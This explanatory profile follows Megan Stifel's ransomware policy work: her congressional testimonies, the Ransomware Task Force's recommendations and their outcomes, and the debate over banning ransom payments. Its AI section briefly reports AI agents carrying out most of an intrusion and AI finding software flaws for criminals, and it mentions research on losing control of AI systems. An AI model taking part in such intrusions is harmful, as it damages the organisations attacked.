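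The hearing showed how poor the figures were. Davis put the average payment for 2020 at $312,493, almost twice Stifel's figure, because he relied on his own company's analysis. Nobody had a full count, and although compulsory reports would have helped count payments, they would still have missed victims who refused to pay and kept quiet.

She also wanted NIST to lead work on the framework, with accompanying toolkits, and offered GCA's help. She asked for recovery funds to restore the systems of local governments and others that provide essential services, so that fewer of them would feel forced to pay criminals. To keep organisations from neglecting security and relying on a rescue, the government could help only those that had used the framework. This safeguard is sensible, but it could exclude the small towns and school districts that most need help. To address this, the task force proposed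 grants for preparation as well.

Stifel asked Congress to open homeland security grants to cybersecurity. She also asked it to build on a bill for state and local governments, with $500 million a year, that the subcommittee's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke, was about to reintroduce. Denis Goulet, New Hampshire's technology chief, told the same hearing that only 36 per cent of states and territories had a dedicated cybersecurity budget. Speaking for herself, Stifel added that a dollar spent on preventing a crime does more than a dollar spent on recovering from it. She wanted some of the money to go to defences that many organisations could share, and reminded members that non-profits depend on contributions. GCA offered that kind of defence, so her advice also served its interests. Her argument is still a good one, since a small town is unlikely to build better protection alone.

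This programme gave government a much larger role than her 2018 paper had. She still wanted companies, non-profits and officials to work together, but now also asked for public money, pressure on foreign states and a legal duty to disclose payments. Two days after the hearing, ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline, which shut down the East Coast's largest fuel pipeline for several days. That autumn Stifel left GCA for IST, where her job included putting the task force's recommendations into practice.

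## What has she done at the Institute for Security and Technology?

Stifel advised IST for several years before she joined its staff. The Org's *Megan Stifel*, a profile in an online staff directory, dates her role as senior policy adviser from November 2017, the year IST was founded. The directory's dates may be unreliable, because it gives the same start date for her job as chief strategy officer, which she began four years later. There is no public account of what she advised on.

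The Institute for Security and Technology announced her appointment on 1 November 2021. She became its first chief strategy officer and also executive director of the Ransomware Task Force, according to her testimony to Congress, *Held for Ransom* (Stifel, 2024).

She also became the main public voice of IST's cybersecurity programme. She set out its 2025 priorities in IST's *Cyber policy experts join IST’s Future of Digital Security team*. They included protecting organisations that are "target rich, cyber poor", such as schools and small hospitals. One project helps hospitals prepare for cyberattacks on the water utilities they rely on. Another brings together 13 organisations to defend schools. IST has also helped Brazil to run its own ransomware task force and is working on one with Mexico.

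Much of this has little to do with ransomware, and Stifel seems to have intended that from the start. She said at a security conference in 2025 that the task force "was never really about ransomware", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Megan Stifel on the Impact of the Ransomware Task Force*. Ransomware was the problem people could agree to work on, and she expected the remedies to have wider benefits.

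### Counting the attacks: the Senate, June 2022

On 7 June 2022 Stifel told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the available figures conflicted. Analyses by CrowdStrike, a security company, and Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency, showed attacks rising 82 per cent and payments 70 per cent from 2020 to 2021. Yet police, governments and insurers were seeing reports of attacks slow down or even fall.

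She thought the two groups were looking at different evidence. Researchers watch the sites where criminals sell or publish stolen data, while police and insurers depend on victims to report attacks, which they often prefer not to do. More gangs were stealing data as well as locking it, which made their attacks easier for researchers to see even if the total number of attacks had not changed.

The government's reporting forms made the problem worse. Victims could report to the FBI or to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps organisations defend their networks. Banks and some other businesses reported suspicious payments to a Treasury bureau. Only the FBI required the internet addresses involved in an attack, and CISA did not ask for account numbers or anything about the attacker. Each agency could therefore collect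 different information about the same crime.

Stifel asked for a common reporting format, which IST was already helping to develop, and a system for agencies and companies to pool what they knew. She also suggested a "safe harbour" from penalties for victims who had done proper checks before paying, reported the attack and cooperated with investigators. This would probably bring in more reports but also make paying less risky for victims, which works against the aim of cutting off the criminals' income.

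Congress had passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act earlier that year. The law will require certain organisations to report attacks and ransom payments, but only once CISA has written the detailed rules. Stifel complained that the timetable gave CISA three and a half years to do this. In April 2026, more than four years after the law passed, CISA had still not issued a final rule.

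### Following the money: House Financial Services, April 2024

Stifel next testified on 16 April 2024, to a subcommittee of the House Committee on Financial Services. In her written statement, she said she joined the House intelligence committee's staff in 1999, a date missing from her biographies. She spent two years there, so she probably started law school in about 2001.

She reported that ransom payments had exceeded $1 billion in 2023, a record. The FBI had received 18 per cent more reports of ransomware than the year before, and 1,193 of them came from critical infrastructure such as hospitals and power companies. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the share of financial institutions hit by ransomware rose from 34 per cent in 2021 to 64 per cent in 2023.

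One of her comparisons is unreliable. She said the average payment rose from $312,493 in 2021 to $1.54 million in the first half of 2023. But the first number is John Davis's figure for 2020, and the second comes from an unrelated Sophos survey. Payments may well have risen sharply, but comparing these two numbers is not a valid way to measure the increase.

In the first of three requests, Stifel asked Congress to reward companies that build secure products instead of rushing to be first to market, citing her own 2018 paper on sustainable cybersecurity. She also wanted banks to teach customers about security, since more than 80 per cent of American households use them for all their banking and most people trust them.

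She mainly asked for more investigators. A victim usually buys cryptocurrency through a regulated business and sends it to the attacker's digital wallet. Cryptocurrency transactions are public, so investigators who quickly learn the wallet's address can follow the money and sometimes seize it. The Justice Department recovered $2.3 million of the Colonial Pipeline ransom this way. But Jacqueline Burns Koven of Chainalysis told the same hearing that criminals can launder a payment within minutes or hours (House Committee on Financial Services, *Held for Ransom*, 2024).

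At IST, Zoë Brammer mapped every kind of business that might see a ransom payment in transit and traced four real attacks. The research suggested that most American organisations required to report suspicious payments did so, but that the government had too few trained people to use the reports. Stifel concluded that agencies needed more staff and training, and two years later she told Congress about staff cuts.

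### Scams and extortion: House Homeland Security, April 2026

On 21 April 2026 Stifel began her testimony to two House subcommittees by saying that the national security threat from ransomware had decreased since 2021, partly because of the work of the task force and Congress. More criminals were now stealing data and threatening to publish it without locking the victim's systems. These attacks are still serious, but they don't shut down pipelines or hospitals.

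She then turned to the services that many kinds of criminals share. One is the residential proxy network, which routes internet traffic through ordinary people's devices so that an attack seems to come from somebody's home. Owners often join unknowingly by installing an app or plugging in a cheap streaming box. In one week in January 2026, Google saw 550 groups of attackers using a single such network. Stifel also blamed careless domain registrars, the companies that sell web addresses. In one sample, 20 of about 3,000 registrars had sold 84 per cent of the malicious domains.

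Stifel criticised the Trump administration politely but extensively. In March 2026 the president had issued a cybersecurity strategy and an order against cybercrime, which both emphasised disrupting criminal groups. She supported that aim but thought they relied too heavily on offence while the government was weakening its defences. CISA had reportedly lost a third of its staff. The FBI had expected budget cuts to halve its cyber division, and the administration's budget contained no money for state and local cybersecurity grants.

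She asked the committee to renew two laws due to expire on 30 September 2026, one protecting companies that share information about threats and the other authorising the state and local grants. She also asked for a firm legal basis for several programmes, including CVE, the worldwide catalogue of software flaws. She repeated her 2021 request for clearer guidance on how companies may lawfully defend themselves.

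Between 2022 and 2026, Stifel's emphasis shifted from information about attacks to what makes them possible. By 2026 she had returned to the argument about market incentives in her 2018 paper, but she was more open to compulsion. She told Congress to consider "subsidies or requirements" where encouragement was not enough.

### What became of the 48 recommendations

IST publishes regular assessments of how far governments and companies have carried out the task force's plan. In 2022 Stifel said that new laws and policies had "aligned with" more than 85 per cent of the recommendations. A year later IST used a stricter test and found significant progress on 24 of the 48. That number had not changed by April 2024. In April 2026 she reported that two more recommendations had reached this level and two had dropped below it, leaving the total at 24.

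| What the task force wanted | What followed | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International coalition | The United States launched the Counter Ransomware Initiative with 30 countries in 2021 | More than 76 member states and organisations |
| Recovery fund | Congress created one in 2021 | Never used for a significant incident |
| Cybersecurity grants for states and towns | Congress created a programme in 2021 | No new money since the original funding ran out in 2025 |
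| Compulsory reports of ransom payments | Congress passed a law in 2022 | No final rule |
| Shared data on insurance claims | Insurers formed a consortium | Significant progress |
| Network for sharing reports of attacks | Early progress | Defunct |
| Duty to consider alternatives before paying | None | No action |

Congress acted on several of the main recommendations within about a year, but the fund has gone unused, the grants have run out of money and the reporting duty has not begun. IST is also judging its own plan. It reports failures candidly, but it measures whether someone has acted on a recommendation, not whether the action reduced crime.

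### Has the threat decreased?

The evidence supports part of Stifel's 2026 claim. She cited Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which found that attackers locked data in 31 per cent of its cases in 2025, down from 39 per cent in 2024. Sophos found the lowest rate of encryption in five years. Coveware reported that the share of victims who pay fell to a record low.

But a smaller share of cases involving encryption does not necessarily mean fewer such cases. Mandiant would have seen more encryption cases in 2025 than in 2024 if its caseload had grown by more than about a quarter. Its clients are also not a random sample of victims. Payment rates have a similar weakness. Koven told the 2024 hearing that fewer victims were paying in 2023, but total payments that year were the highest on record.

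The totals have fallen less than the rates. Stifel cited an estimate of just under $1 billion in worldwide payments in 2025, compared with about $1.1 billion in 2023. Ransomware losses reported to the FBI fell from almost $60 million to $32 million over the same period. However, these reported losses are a small fraction of the real cost, and victims reported another $122 million in losses from data extortion in 2025. Two attacks in Britain that year cost its economy billions.

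Stifel claimed only that the *national security* threat had decreased, which is easier to defend than a claim that crime had. If criminals lock fewer critical systems, the danger to the country has probably fallen even if their income hasn't fallen much. But nobody has a reliable count of those attacks. In 2022 she told the Senate that such statistics were at best estimates from the point of view of one company or agency, and the law meant to provide better ones is still not in force.

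It is also hard to say how much credit the task force deserves. Police operations have broken up several large gangs, and the government made ransomware a higher priority, much as the task force had recommended. But Coveware emphasises better backups, and Koven thought stricter insurance policies had driven the 2022 fall in payments.

### Should governments ban ransom payments?

Supporters of a ban on ransom payments argue that criminals attack for money, so they would stop if victims could not pay. A victim who pays may be acting sensibly, but the payment funds attacks on others. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called for a blanket ban in 2024, according to *Debate over ransomware payments*.

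All of the task force's working groups raised the idea of a ban in 2021, but the members did not recommend one because too few organisations could survive an attack without paying, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Unpacking a Potential Ban on Ransom Payments*. The co-chairs returned to the question on 10 April 2024. *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments* (Daniel, Davis and colleagues, 2024) proposed 16 milestones for governments and companies to meet before a ban, covering preparation, deterrence, disruption and response. Stifel was one of its eight authors.

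They accepted that a ban could eventually reduce crime, but argued on the Institute for Security and Technology's website that imposing one now would probably do more harm than good. Some victims would pay secretly, so the police would learn less. If the government exempted hospitals, criminals would concentrate on them. If it allowed victims to apply for permission to pay, few would wait for an answer while their systems were down. Criminals might also attack essential services to see whether the government would give way. Some governments had already forbidden their own agencies to pay, and attacks on those agencies had not clearly fallen.

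Kemba Walden, another co-chair and a former acting national cyber director, told the 2024 hearing that an immediate ban could bankrupt small businesses and rural hospitals. But she called a ban "the North Star", meaning it was still the goal. Reed reported in *CISA director says banning ransomware payments is off the table* that Jen Easterly, then the head of CISA, did not "see it happening" in the United States.

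This position could postpone a ban forever, because preparation is never complete and organisations that can still pay have less reason to prepare. According to Government Technology, cybersecurity strategist Robert Knake suggested one solution, a ban whose penalties start low and rise over several years. This would give organisations time to prepare and a deadline, although a poor school district might still miss it.

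Stifel has personally said less about a ban on ransom payments than Walden has. At the 2024 hearing, she stressed that criminals often choose "cyber poor" victims and can drive them out of business, as CyberScoop's *Ex-White House cyber official says ransomware payment ban is a ways off* reported. She told Government Technology that the lack of reports made it difficult to choose the right policy. By April 2026 she was more willing to act, and told Congress there was "no better time" to look for ways to discourage payments, since fewer victims were already paying. Her examples were requiring victims to work with the police or explore alternatives before paying, neither of which would forbid a payment.

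Britain is about to test a stricter approach. On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would ban ransom payments by operators of critical infrastructure and by public bodies, including schools, councils and hospitals. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026) argues that criminals will lose interest in victims who cannot pay. Medium and large organisations will have to report attacks within 72 hours, and smaller businesses will share £90 million of support. The measures still have to pass Parliament as part of a National Security Bill.

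The government does not plan to publish a full list of the infrastructure companies covered by the ban. Alexander Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, asked how the ban would deter attackers who cannot tell whether a victim may pay, and got no answer. He also noted that ministers had said nothing more about an earlier plan to make other victims notify officials before paying, the kind of rule Stifel has wanted since 2021. Britain would therefore forbid more payments than she has proposed, but would give investigators less chance to intervene in those that remain legal.

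### What she has said about AI

Stifel has said little publicly about artificial intelligence, and almost all of it concerns cybercrime. At the 2024 hearing, Representative Young Kim asked her how AI would change ransomware. The transcript attributes the reply to Koven, but Stifel almost certainly gave it. The speaker uses Stifel's vocabulary, such as "other members of the task force" and a "more sustainable digital future", and a later witness recalls that "Megan" had been talking about AI.

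The speaker thought that AI was having a limited effect so far, mostly by helping criminals send more fraudulent emails, but worried about more convincing deepfakes. Defenders could use AI too, for example to decide which software updates to install first. The speaker ended with a general call for risk-based AI governance.

Two years later Stifel was more alarmed. In her 2026 testimony she described four changes to watch:

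- AI can sort through huge quantities of stolen data. It had apparently helped to produce more than 2,500 intelligence reports from data stolen from the Mexican government.
- It can automate routine work such as writing fraudulent emails, so crime could stay profitable even if fewer victims pay.
- It can run an intrusion. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic had published the first evidence of AI agents carrying out most of one.
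- It can find unknown flaws in software. If the companies' claims about their newest models were true, or became true, she expected cybercrime to be "irrevocably altered".

The last change matters most for her other proposals. Defenders have long relied on flaws being hard to find, and on having time to install an update before criminals exploit the flaw it fixes. AI could remove both advantages. Stifel also warned that the programmes that handle reports of flaws were already receiving far more of them, which might overwhelm the existing system. She thought defenders could still gain the advantage over attackers, but only if the new tools reach small utilities and ordinary consumers as well as large companies.

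IST does much more work on AI than this, and her colleagues lead a good part of it. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI agent, joined in August 2023 to set up its work on AI trust and safety, according to IST's *IST announces Steve Kelly as its first Chief Trust Officer* (2023). IST now studies the use of AI in nuclear command systems, oversight of models that could improve themselves, and signs that people are losing control of an AI system. Stifel is not known to have written any of that research, and she gives no view on most of these subjects in her testimonies.

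### Chief operating officer

On 10 September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology divided much of its work between two new centres. Nicholas Leiserson, a former White House cyber official who had helped Stifel prepare her April testimony, became president of the Center for Advancing Cybersecurity. That centre took over the projects on schools, water systems and foreign ransomware task forces. Kelly became president of the Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability, which works on nuclear risk, crisis communication and competition with China.

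Stifel became chief operating officer, a post that Jaclyn Goudie had held while Stifel was chief strategy officer. The announcement's only sentence on the new role describes its purpose as "continued alignment and quality of service across the organization". This suggests that she now oversees operations across the institute, including the centres, while Leiserson directs the cybersecurity work. The announcement lists no specific duties and leaves it unclear whether she is still executive director of the task force.
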